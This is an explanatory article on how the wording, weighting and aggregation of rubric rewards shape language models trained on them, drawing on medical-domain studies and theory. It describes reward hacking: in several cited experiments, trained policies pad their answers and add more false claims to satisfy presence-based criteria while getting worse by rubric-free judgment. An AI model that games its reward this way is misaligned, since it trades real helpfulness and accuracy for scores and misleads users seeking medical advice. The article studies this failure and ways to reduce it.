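# How the wording of a rubric shapes language models trained on rubric rewards

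## What is a rubric reward, and how can its wording reach the trained model?

A rubric reward is a score that developers use to train a language model on tasks with no single right answer. The model writes an answer to a prompt, such as a patient's question. A second language model, the grader, decides whether the answer meets each criterion in a rubric, which is a list written for that prompt ("explains why the foot turns red", "lists warning signs that need urgent care"). Each criterion has a weight that sets how much it counts. A formula combines the verdicts into one number, usually between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and they compare it with the base model, which is the same model before rubric training.

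Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the term "rubric" to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an examiner's unspoken sense of quality into criteria that different markers can apply in the same way. Small differences in the wording of these criteria, such as "names a possible cause" versus "names at least three possible causes", can train a policy to behave differently.

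Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its good answers. It works best where a program can check the result, such as whether a sum matches the answer key or code passes its tests. No such check exists for a question like "why does my foot turn red after surgery?" The usual workaround is a preference-based reward model, a network trained on many pairwise comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that these networks rely on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. A rubric is a compromise between an answer key and a preference-based reward model. Each criterion is narrow enough for a yes-or-no check, and a dozen of them can cover a messy question. An answer key is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

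### From fixed principles to a list for every prompt

Written rules were used to steer training before rubric rewards existed. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) trained a harmless assistant with about ten principles in plain English. In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle, then learned from the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the better one under a principle. Those choices trained a preference model, which supplied the reward. In this second stage, the wording of a principle reached the policy only indirectly, through the comparisons and the preference model trained on them.

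In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI objected that a guideline like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI judge to decide what harm is. They replaced such guidelines with small yes-or-no propositions: the answer contains a short apology, the answer uses judgmental language, the answer states that it cannot comply. A grader estimated the probability that each proposition was true. To compute the reward, they added a weighted sum of those estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. They didn't train a preference model on the rules first, because they feared that doing so would lose some of the specification. Their rules still came in fixed sets, one for each kind of response they wanted (a flat refusal, a gentle refusal, compliance).

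Gunjal and colleagues gave each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts its own list of criteria. A language model read the prompt and a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria, and labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. These criteria can include details that general principles about being helpful or harmless don't contain. For example, one medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. An Essential criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, and an Important one requires it to explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

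In the best version of the method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. A model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on a medical benchmark than one trained with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The more common practice of summing separate verdicts on each criterion did somewhat worse.

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat a constitution and a prompt's rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. They also point out that rubrics are texts, so their wording and format can change the scores a grader gives. They add that researchers have studied this side of rubrics less than the mathematical side.

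### HealthBench and RubricHub

Two collections of rubrics recur in the experiments. One is HealthBench (2025), which contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes it. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but another 34 "consensus" criteria apply across many conversations and cover critical behaviour such as sending someone to the emergency room.

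HealthBench weights run from −10 to 10. An answer that meets a criterion with a negative weight has the fault it describes and loses points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). Such criteria are fairly common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, of which 28,962 described content to show and 12,218 content to avoid. Researchers mostly use HealthBench as a test, though Gunjal and colleagues also trained on part of it.

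In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate about 110,000 rubrics for prompts in science, medicine, instruction following, writing and chat. A model first drafted criteria from the prompt and a reference answer. The pipeline then merged drafts from several models, with instructions to combine two criteria only if they meant exactly the same thing. Finally, a model compared two strong answers and added stricter criteria to tell them apart. Medical and writing prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each, all with positive weights.

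One published sample concerns a patient whose foot turns red when it is on the floor after ankle surgery. Its rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points. Three of them, worth 28 points together, reward nearly the same explanation, that gravity makes blood pool in the lowered foot. The last five look like products of the hardening step. They require the exact terms "dependent rubor" and "vasomotor instability", a closing passage that begins with "Disclaimer:", a numbered list of warnings with bold headings, and a section titled "What to Expect Next". These five are worth 42 points, or 18% of the total, and a doctor could explain the red foot well without earning any of them.

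Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on RubricHub, and it scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 of OpenAI's far larger GPT-5. That is impressive for a small model, but HealthBench is also graded with rubrics, so we can't tell from this score whether rubric training improves anything that rubrics leave out. Most published experiments use open models of about this size or smaller, and medicine is the most common subject. It is uncertain how far their results carry over to the largest models.

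### From verdicts to a number

The usual way of combining verdicts is additive aggregation, a weighted average:

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and v is 1 if the grader decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. When all weights are positive, the reward is the answer's coverage, the weighted share of the rubric it meets. *ExecRubrics* (2026) observes that rubric systems still largely rely on this kind of weighted sum.

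Researchers adjust the formula for negative weights in different ways. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other fields, subtracts the penalties, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for each fault an answer avoids and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all weights.

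The difference matters more than it seems. Take a rubric with 8 points for good content and a 2-point penalty for naming a wrong drug. A blank answer has no good content and names no drug. Under the subtracting formula it earns 0, while under the formula of Mahmoud and colleagues it earns 0.2 for staying silent. (Their own training runs avoid the issue, since they use RubricHub, where every weight is positive.)

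The grader follows a prompt to reach its verdicts. In RubricHub's version, the grader receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns a short explanation with a true-or-false verdict. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them. But if the criterion introduces examples with "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer need not contain those examples. So an answer that mentions only cramps meets the criterion "mentions side effects such as nausea and constipation" but not "mentions nausea and constipation".

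### From the number to the policy

Many rubric experiments feed the reward into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt: 16 in the work of Gunjal and colleagues, 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The grader scores them all. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, by the formula that *DAPO* (2025) gives in describing GRPO:

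advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage means that the answer scored above its group's average, and the update makes its text more likely, while a negative advantage has the opposite effect. (Li and colleagues train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.) The absolute reward hardly matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers" and explains that every token, or word fragment, in an answer gets the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces a pointless paragraph in an above-average answer as strongly as the sentence that raised its score.

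Suppose someone writes that they have crushing chest pain, and the rubric for this prompt has four criteria:

- A, weight 4: tells the user to call emergency services now.
- B, weight 1: uses plain language.
- C, weight 3: names at least three possible causes.
- D, weight 2: includes a reminder that the answer does not replace a doctor.

The policy writes four answers. X is a two-sentence warning that this could be a heart attack, with advice to call an ambulance now. Y is a page about heartburn, pulled muscles and anxiety, with a careful reminder to see a doctor at some point. Z covers everything, and W is advice to rest.

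| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, short and correct | A, B | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| Y, long and wrong | B, C, D | 0.6 | +0.16 |
| Z, complete | A, B, C, D | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| W, short and wrong | B | 0.1 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. Software packages compute the standard deviation in two ways, and *OR Else* (2026) warns that the choice affects the estimate. Here the other convention would make all four advantages slightly smaller without changing their signs. The update makes the model less likely to give the answer that might save the user's life and more likely to give the page-long answer about heartburn.

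The right decision (A) is worth 4 points, more than any other single item, but C and D together are worth 5, so an answer that misses the decision can outscore one that gets it right. If A were worth 6 points, X would beat Y.

Z gets by far the strongest push, but that can make training end well only if the policy can write answers like Z often enough. Without Z in the group, the mean drops to 0.4, and X and Y both have positive advantages, with Y's twice as large as X's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a reason to expect such groups: a correct decision about urgency takes clinical reasoning that a small policy does not reliably have, while a reminder to stay hydrated takes almost nothing beyond its earlier training. If both criteria carry the same weight, the reward does not favor the harder one.

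### The policy does not read the rubric

In the standard set-up, the policy does not receive the rubric during training, so the wording of a criterion can affect the policy only by changing the grader's verdict. In Mahmoud and colleagues' set-up, for example, the policy receives only the user's message, and the grader separately receives the rubric. An exception is RuscaRL, a method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses as a comparison, which gives the policy rubrics as a scaffold while it writes its practice answers.

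Mahmoud and colleagues also compared giving a model the rubric with training it on rubric rewards. They put the criteria in the policy's instructions and had a panel of three stronger models grade the answers. With the criteria, the untrained base model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. None of the rubric-trained checkpoints they examined scored as high without the criteria in their instructions.

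The arithmetic implies that two wordings train the same model if they produce the same verdicts on every answer the policy writes, however different they sound to a person. If every answer in a group meets a criterion, or none does, that criterion has no effect on the update, because under the weighted average it shifts all the rewards equally and subtracting the mean removes the shift. So a warning against a fault the policy never commits has no effect, however well it is worded. A criterion can have a large effect, even if it is clumsily worded, when it distinguishes between the answers the policy is currently producing.

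The chest-pain example shows that a small change in a rubric's wording can affect training. If C changes from "at least three possible causes" to "at least one possible cause", X now meets it because it already mentions a heart attack. X's reward rises to 0.8 and its advantage goes from −0.16 to +0.52, while Y's advantage falls from +0.16 to −0.07. The update now favours X, the short correct answer, even though the policy's input doesn't include the rubric's wording.

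That edit works by changing what the criteria name. The policy gains reward by supplying whatever a criterion mentions, often by adding text, and gains nothing from qualities that no criterion mentions. Another route is the grader's interpretation of the criteria. A lenient grader that accepted one cause where the original C requires three would have produced the same numbers as the rewording. The last route is the rule for combining verdicts. A rule that gave no reward to any answer that failed A would have cut Y's reward to zero without any change to the criteria.

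## What happens when most criteria ask for something to be present?

Most criteria in current rubrics reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, or a reminder to see a doctor. Mahmoud and colleagues call these presence-based criteria. An answer meets an absence-based criterion only if it does not contain something, such as an error or an invented detail. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubrics dominated by presence-based criteria, its rubric scores rose, but judges who did not see the rubrics thought its answers had become worse.

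An inaccurate grader could cause that by crediting criteria that an answer doesn't meet, and another part of the same study covers such errors. But the grader here was a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the majority of three frontier models on 92% of medical criteria. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, trained for five passes over 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub with answers limited to 2,000 tokens.

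### What the rubrics ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues took 500 prompts with 12,956 criteria, about 26 per prompt, and had a language model sort the criteria by what the grader must check.

| Type | Category | Share of weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Specific assertion | 49.4% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy |
| Presence | List of items | 17.9% | Lists at least three symptoms |
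| Presence | Style | 11.3% | Uses clear, jargon-free language |
| Presence | Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider |
| Presence | Topic mention | 3.3% | Discusses treatment options |
| Absence | Constraint | 5.0% | Does not invent eligibility criteria |
| Absence | Verified correctness | 3.6% | Contains no medically incorrect statements |

Presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The sorting is a bit rough. For example, "jargon-free" is counted as presence-based but arguably describes an absence. But even if we counted the whole style category as absence-based, presence-based criteria would keep almost 79% of the weight.

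The way Li and colleagues built RubricHub probably explains much of this. They drew its criteria from good answers, which show what to include but not which mistakes their writers avoided. They left out penalties because a model trained without them scored better, which they attributed to graders' low accuracy on negative criteria.

### Judges with and without the rubric

To test the result, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare the trained model's answers with the base model's. When given the rubric, the judges chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the base model's answer on 78.4% of prompts.

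On 432 of the 500 prompts, there was a majority winner both when the judges used the rubric and when they didn't. The winner was the same on only 120 of those prompts. On 304 of them (70%), the judges picked the trained model when they used the rubric and the base model when they didn't.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness, the one quality that coverage measures fairly directly, rose from 4.56 to 5.63. Conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, relevance fell by 1.10 points and factual correctness by 0.85, while safety barely changed. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89, so the judges did not think the gain in completeness made up for the losses.

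The reward rose over training because answers met more of the presence-based criteria. The share of these criteria that answers met, counted by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For absence-based criteria, which ask answers to avoid faults, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After multiplying by the weights, the first change raised the reward by about 13.4 percentage points and the second lowered it by about 0.2.

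However, the rubric-free judges were told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. I think that rule is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the base model's shorter answers.

### A repeat with another grader

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting with a single random seed, so chance could have affected the size of the effect. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same model for three passes over the same medical data with a different grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 20.3% to 35.3%, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell from 40.4% to 37.2%, close to what Mahmoud and colleagues found. The answers deteriorated much more, though. Their average length grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, about as long as the 2,000-token limit allows, and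 they beat the base model's answers in only 3.1% of comparisons by a judge that used no rubric.

In one of their samples, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model gives a reasonable answer, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". Then it adds a note on emergencies, signs off again, and starts over with "Detailed Information". It recommends the same three antihistamines four times before the text breaks off.

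The harm was milder in science in both studies. With a strong grader, the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric in Mahmoud and colleagues' run and 38.6% in Ryu and colleagues' run.

These win rates can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used the original instructions for their main results, then checked some models with different ones. Changing only the instructions raised the win rates of two models trained with modified rewards, whose answers averaged about 6,700 characters, from 20.7% to 88.6% and from 14.3% to 65.2%. Ryu and colleagues did not report this check for the ordinary coverage reward because its win rates were already so low. A judge with other instructions might rate long answers much higher, so the headline win rates deserve less trust than the ratings of particular qualities.

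### More claims, and more false ones

Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during their training run. To check whether length rose along with rubric scores, they compared answers to the same prompts at eight checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training). They also counted the total number of factual claims in the answers and the number that were false.

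Computing a correlation between rubric coverage and false claims across all prompts and checkpoints is misleading because prompts differ in difficulty. Hard prompts produce both low coverage and many errors, so answers that meet more of the rubric seem to have no more false claims, or even fewer.

Suppose that on an easy prompt, training raises coverage from 60% to 70% and false claims from 1 to 2. On a hard prompt, it raises coverage from 20% to 30% and false claims from 5 to 6. False claims rose with coverage on both prompts, yet the correlation between coverage and false claims across all four answers is −0.88. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

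The fix is to subtract each prompt's own average from its values:

adjusted value = value at this checkpoint − average for this prompt over all checkpoints

In the example, the correlation between the adjusted values is +1. In the real data, the adjusted correlations were much weaker but pointed the same way:

| Correlation with | Presence-based satisfaction | Absence-based satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
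| Answer length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Total claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| False claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, but false claims did not make up a larger share of all claims (last row). This suggests that the model learned to say more while being wrong about as often as before, rather than learning to make things up. If so, a stronger model with a lower error rate might add fewer false claims for the same growth in length, though nobody has tested this with these rubrics on a frontier model.

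These correlations can't show that presence-based criteria cause the growth, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Subtracting a prompt's average removes the effect of difficulty, but any two quantities that both rise during training will still correlate, whatever the reason. Satisfaction of absence-based criteria hardly changed over training, so we should expect its correlation with length to be near zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the harm to the weighted sum, because meeting easy criteria can compensate for missing a critical one.

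Ryu and colleagues come closer to a causal test because they changed the reward. They describe coverage as a measure of recall: how much of the wanted content an answer includes. Precision would be the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Under the ordinary reward, recall rose from 22.6% to 35.7% while precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. They then trained models on a combination of the two:

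reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, so a high value on one part can't make up for a value near zero on the other. A larger β puts more weight on recall. With β = 1.25, the model reached the same recall as before (35.8%) with answers less than half as long, so more than half the text in the ordinary model's answers was unnecessary even for earning rubric points. The ordinary model wrote it because the reward didn't penalize it. With β = 1, recall was a little lower, at 32.5%, but the model beat its base in 68.0% of comparisons.

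### HealthBench and more balanced rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their analysis on HealthBench, where presence-based criteria have 76.1% of the weight and absence-based criteria 22.5%. The pattern was the same but weaker. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, satisfaction of absence-based criteria stayed at about 71%, and answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

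Changes in the rubric-free ratings, on the seven-point scale, were as follows:

| Quality | RubricHub, Mahmoud and colleagues | RubricHub, Ryu and colleagues | HealthBench, Mahmoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.51 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −1.13 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −4.44 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −1.90 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | −0.48 | +0.03 |
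| Overall | −1.02 | −1.65 | −0.24 |

The smaller effects on HealthBench don't show that more balanced rubrics do less harm, though Mahmoud and colleagues call them consistent with HealthBench's better balance. The team didn't train a model on HealthBench, but gave its prompts to the model trained on RubricHub. The judges behind these ratings never saw HealthBench's criteria either, so the balance of those criteria can't explain why the ratings fell less. More likely, the prompts drew out less padding.

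Absence-based criteria may help judges notice bad answers. On RubricHub prompts where judges without the rubric preferred the base model, judges with the rubric agreed in only 51 of 355 cases (14%). On HealthBench, where more of the criteria are absence-based, they agreed in 170 of 407 (42%). This is weak evidence, because the prompts differ too.

### Why nobody can list all the faults

Mahmoud and colleagues explain why it is hard to write enough absence-based criteria, even if a lack of them is the problem. For any one question, a doctor can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer needs, and the list is usually short. But an answer can be misleading, bloated, off the point, overconfident or subtly false in more ways than anyone could write down.

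One HealthBench criterion penalizes answers that list a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. This check is useful, and a physician presumably thought of it because the mistake is plausible. But it doesn't catch a wrong dose or a paragraph repeated four times.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward to what economists call an incomplete contract, which doesn't cover every circumstance because writing a complete one is impossible or too expensive. The paper recommends that designers assume the reward will differ from what people want, and plan for it.

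A catch-all criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers every medical error, but the grader gives only one verdict for the whole answer. The first error loses the criterion's full weight, and further errors don't lower the score. Before training, the base model's answers met only 36.2% of the verified-correctness criteria by weight, so many answers already failed such criteria and more errors would not have lowered their scores. This may be why satisfaction of those criteria rose slightly, to 39.1%, while the rubric-free judges saw more errors.

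Ryu and colleagues added two catch-all criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct. The win rate over the base model rose from 3.1% to 4.3%, and answers still averaged 8,457 characters. Raising the weights of the existing absence-based criteria raised the win rate to 8.5% but hardly shortened the answers. If every answer in a group contains some padding, they all fail the necessity criterion, so that criterion has no effect on the update.

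Faults may also be harder to recognise than content. Ryu and colleagues found that their grader's judgments had a correlation of 0.72 with the majority vote of three frontier models on whether an answer met a criterion, but 0.53 on whether a sentence was necessary.

### What theory predicts for the qualities left out

The idea that an optimiser sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out is older than rubric rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of it, under stated conditions, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

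Their model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility rises with each. A constraint limits how much of everything can exist at once, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, its lowest possible value. The person gives an AI system a proxy goal that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and does not depend on the others.

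Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have settled.

This alone doesn't mean that the person ends up worse off, since the gains could outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any level we choose. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which is typical where there are diminishing returns, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

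Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to 0. Utility drops to about 14.1 even though the proxy rises.

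In rubric training, coverage conflicts most with conciseness, because every extra sentence might meet another criterion but also takes up space and the reader's attention. In the run by Ryu and colleagues, the conciseness rating fell to 1.14 on a scale that starts at 1. Accuracy conflicts less directly with coverage, since a long answer can be correct, and it fell less. Safety conflicts least, because many of these rubrics reward caveats.

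The theorems don't fit this case exactly, because they assume that optimisation runs to completion, whereas rubric training stops after a few hundred updates. These rubrics also include correctness, though with a small weight. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a milder result that fits better. It adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect the tasks that their employer can't easily measure. In the adapted model, an AI system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the designer really values. Qualities outside the evaluation then get less effort than is ideal, but not necessarily none, so this result alone does not predict that training will make a model worse.

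Both theories depend on competition between qualities, so the harm should be small where there is little competition. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on instruction-following prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. On the 81 validation prompts, perfect scores rose from 21 to 30, while the average answer shrank by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. Length showed no clear trend over the training batches, so I wouldn't read much into the drop, but there was no sign of the growth seen in the medical runs.

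Human experts in machine learning also preferred a rubric-trained model in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They compared research plans from a 30-billion-parameter model before and after training, and chose the trained model's plan in 70.0% of annotations. They gave the trained model's plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 before training. The experts also judged whether the plans met the rubric's criteria (79.8% met after training, against 73.8% before), so their preference was probably not independent of the rubric.

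## Is the wording at fault, or the way the criteria are added up?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the harm to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to the weighted sum, in which easy extras can make up for a missed decision, as they did in the chest-pain example. If this is the cause, a different formula should help even when the wording of every criterion stays the same. The paper tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

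### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The researchers trained each model for 300 steps on RubricHub's medical prompts, with three random seeds for each main setting, and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score under each conversation's own criteria, the same kind of checklist the model trains on. Appropriateness is the score under the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

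Training Qwen3-4B on the ordinary weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. On Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested a checkpoint every 50 steps on 300 prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and to 23.8 by the end.

One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One of them rules out an emergency referral so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

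DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both tests. On the consensus criteria, it agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's agreement score). The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Grading by Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader, gave a drop in appropriateness of only 8.2 points.

### The same criteria under other formulas

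Gunjal and colleagues call the usual weighted sum explicit aggregation, and a single rating for the whole rubric implicit aggregation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares the original rubric, the researchers' own method, ProRubric, and an option in between. The in-between option keeps the criteria's exact wording but sorts them into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. ProRubric uses the same groups, but a language model rewrites each one as a short paragraph with a failure clause. This clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which the answer gets none of the group's points.

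These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three seeds for the trained models:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
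| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points over the weighted sum, and the worst of its three runs (31.9) beat the best run with the sum (28.4). Rating the whole list at once did as well as ProRubric. None of these changes reduced coverage, but each recovered less than 40% of the original loss. ProRubric, for example, recovered 10.8 of 28.1 points. The recovery was larger at 8B, where ProRubric regained 16.3 of 33 points.

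Repeated runs of one setting often differ by two or three points, so differences of that size between the better variants mean little, and it is unclear whether failure clauses help in medicine. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, so strictness doesn't seem to be what matters either. In all the better variants, the policy can no longer collect points for one criterion in isolation.

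The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the arithmetic, because changing the formula also changed the grader's task. The grader reads all the criteria in a group, with an instruction that all must hold, and returns one verdict, rather than separate verdicts that a program multiplies together. It may be stricter when it reads the criteria together. A single rating for the whole list gives the grader even more freedom, since it can mark an answer down for padding that no criterion mentions.

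Implicit aggregation also has a theoretical drawback. In an informal analysis of pairwise comparisons, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that when one verdict covers K equally weighted criteria, the information the policy gets about any single criterion falls with the square of K. With 25 criteria, it would get about 1/625 of what a separate comparison gives. In the medical runs, however, coverage was not lower with implicit aggregation.

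### Changes that left the sum in place

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. Length could still be part of the problem, since the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the base model's. ProRubric provides stronger evidence against length as the cause, because its answers were 44% longer than the shortened ones and scored almost 10 points higher.

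For the new weights, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria (13.5% of all criteria), set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and added a small penalty for needless tests. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3. In the chest-pain example, raising criterion A from 4 to 6 points was enough to fix the order of X and Y, but real rubrics have far more criteria. If all of them started with equal weights, the change would have raised the critical ones from about 14% of the available points to about 38%, so most of the reward would still have come from other criteria.

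*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equally weighted criteria do not affect the reward equally when a grader gives continuous scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. This is because the grader separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others.

A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting from the base model. At weak settings, it lowered coverage and barely changed appropriateness. At the strongest setting, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was only 1.8 points above the base model's. The penalty therefore helped mainly by preventing the model from learning. ProRubric with a medium penalty was a better compromise, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

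The training data did not cause the collapse by itself. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, it reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the base model. Its ordinary HealthBench score was 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's 34.7, though it lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions. A 4B model can evidently do well on both appropriateness and ordinary HealthBench, which weakens the researchers' description of ProRubric's remaining gap as a trade-off.

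### What grouping does to the incentive

The reward for grouped criteria is again a weighted average, but over groups:

reward = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + WₖSₖ) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

Here k is the number of groups, W is the summed weight of a group's criteria, and S is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. (For a criterion that describes a fault, meeting it means avoiding the fault.)

Now let p be the probability that the policy's answer meets a given criterion. Under the ordinary sum, a small increase in p raises the expected reward at a fixed rate, the criterion's share of the total weight. With groups, the derivative is:

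rate = (weight of the group ÷ total weight) × (p of each other criterion in the group, multiplied together)

So improving on one criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to how likely the answer is to meet the rest of the group. For example, a group might have two equally weighted criteria: a correct decision about urgency, which the policy gets right in 20% of answers, and a reminder to drink water, which it includes in 90%. Under the ordinary sum, the same improvement in either adds the same reward. With grouping, the reward rises at 0.9 times the group's share of the weight for the decision and 0.2 times for the reminder, so the same improvement adds 4.5 times as much reward when it is in the decision.

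The formula assumes that meeting one criterion does not affect the chance of meeting another, which is rarely true of real answers. If the policy almost never meets several criteria in a group, the product is also close to zero, and progress on any one of them barely increases the reward.

This problem is worst when a single group of criteria covers the whole rubric. In those runs, 63–66% of the groups of sampled answers received identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. This may explain the single-group version's lower coverage.

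### The chest-pain answers again

Suppose we form two groups from the chest-pain rubric, each worth 5 points. The first contains A (call emergency services, 4 points) and B (plain language, 1 point), and the second contains C (at least three causes, 3 points) and D (the reminder about doctors, 2 points). The last column adds a failure clause to the second group, "fails if the answer does not tell the user to call for help."

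| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped | Grouped, with failure clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, short and correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y, long and wrong | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Z, complete | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
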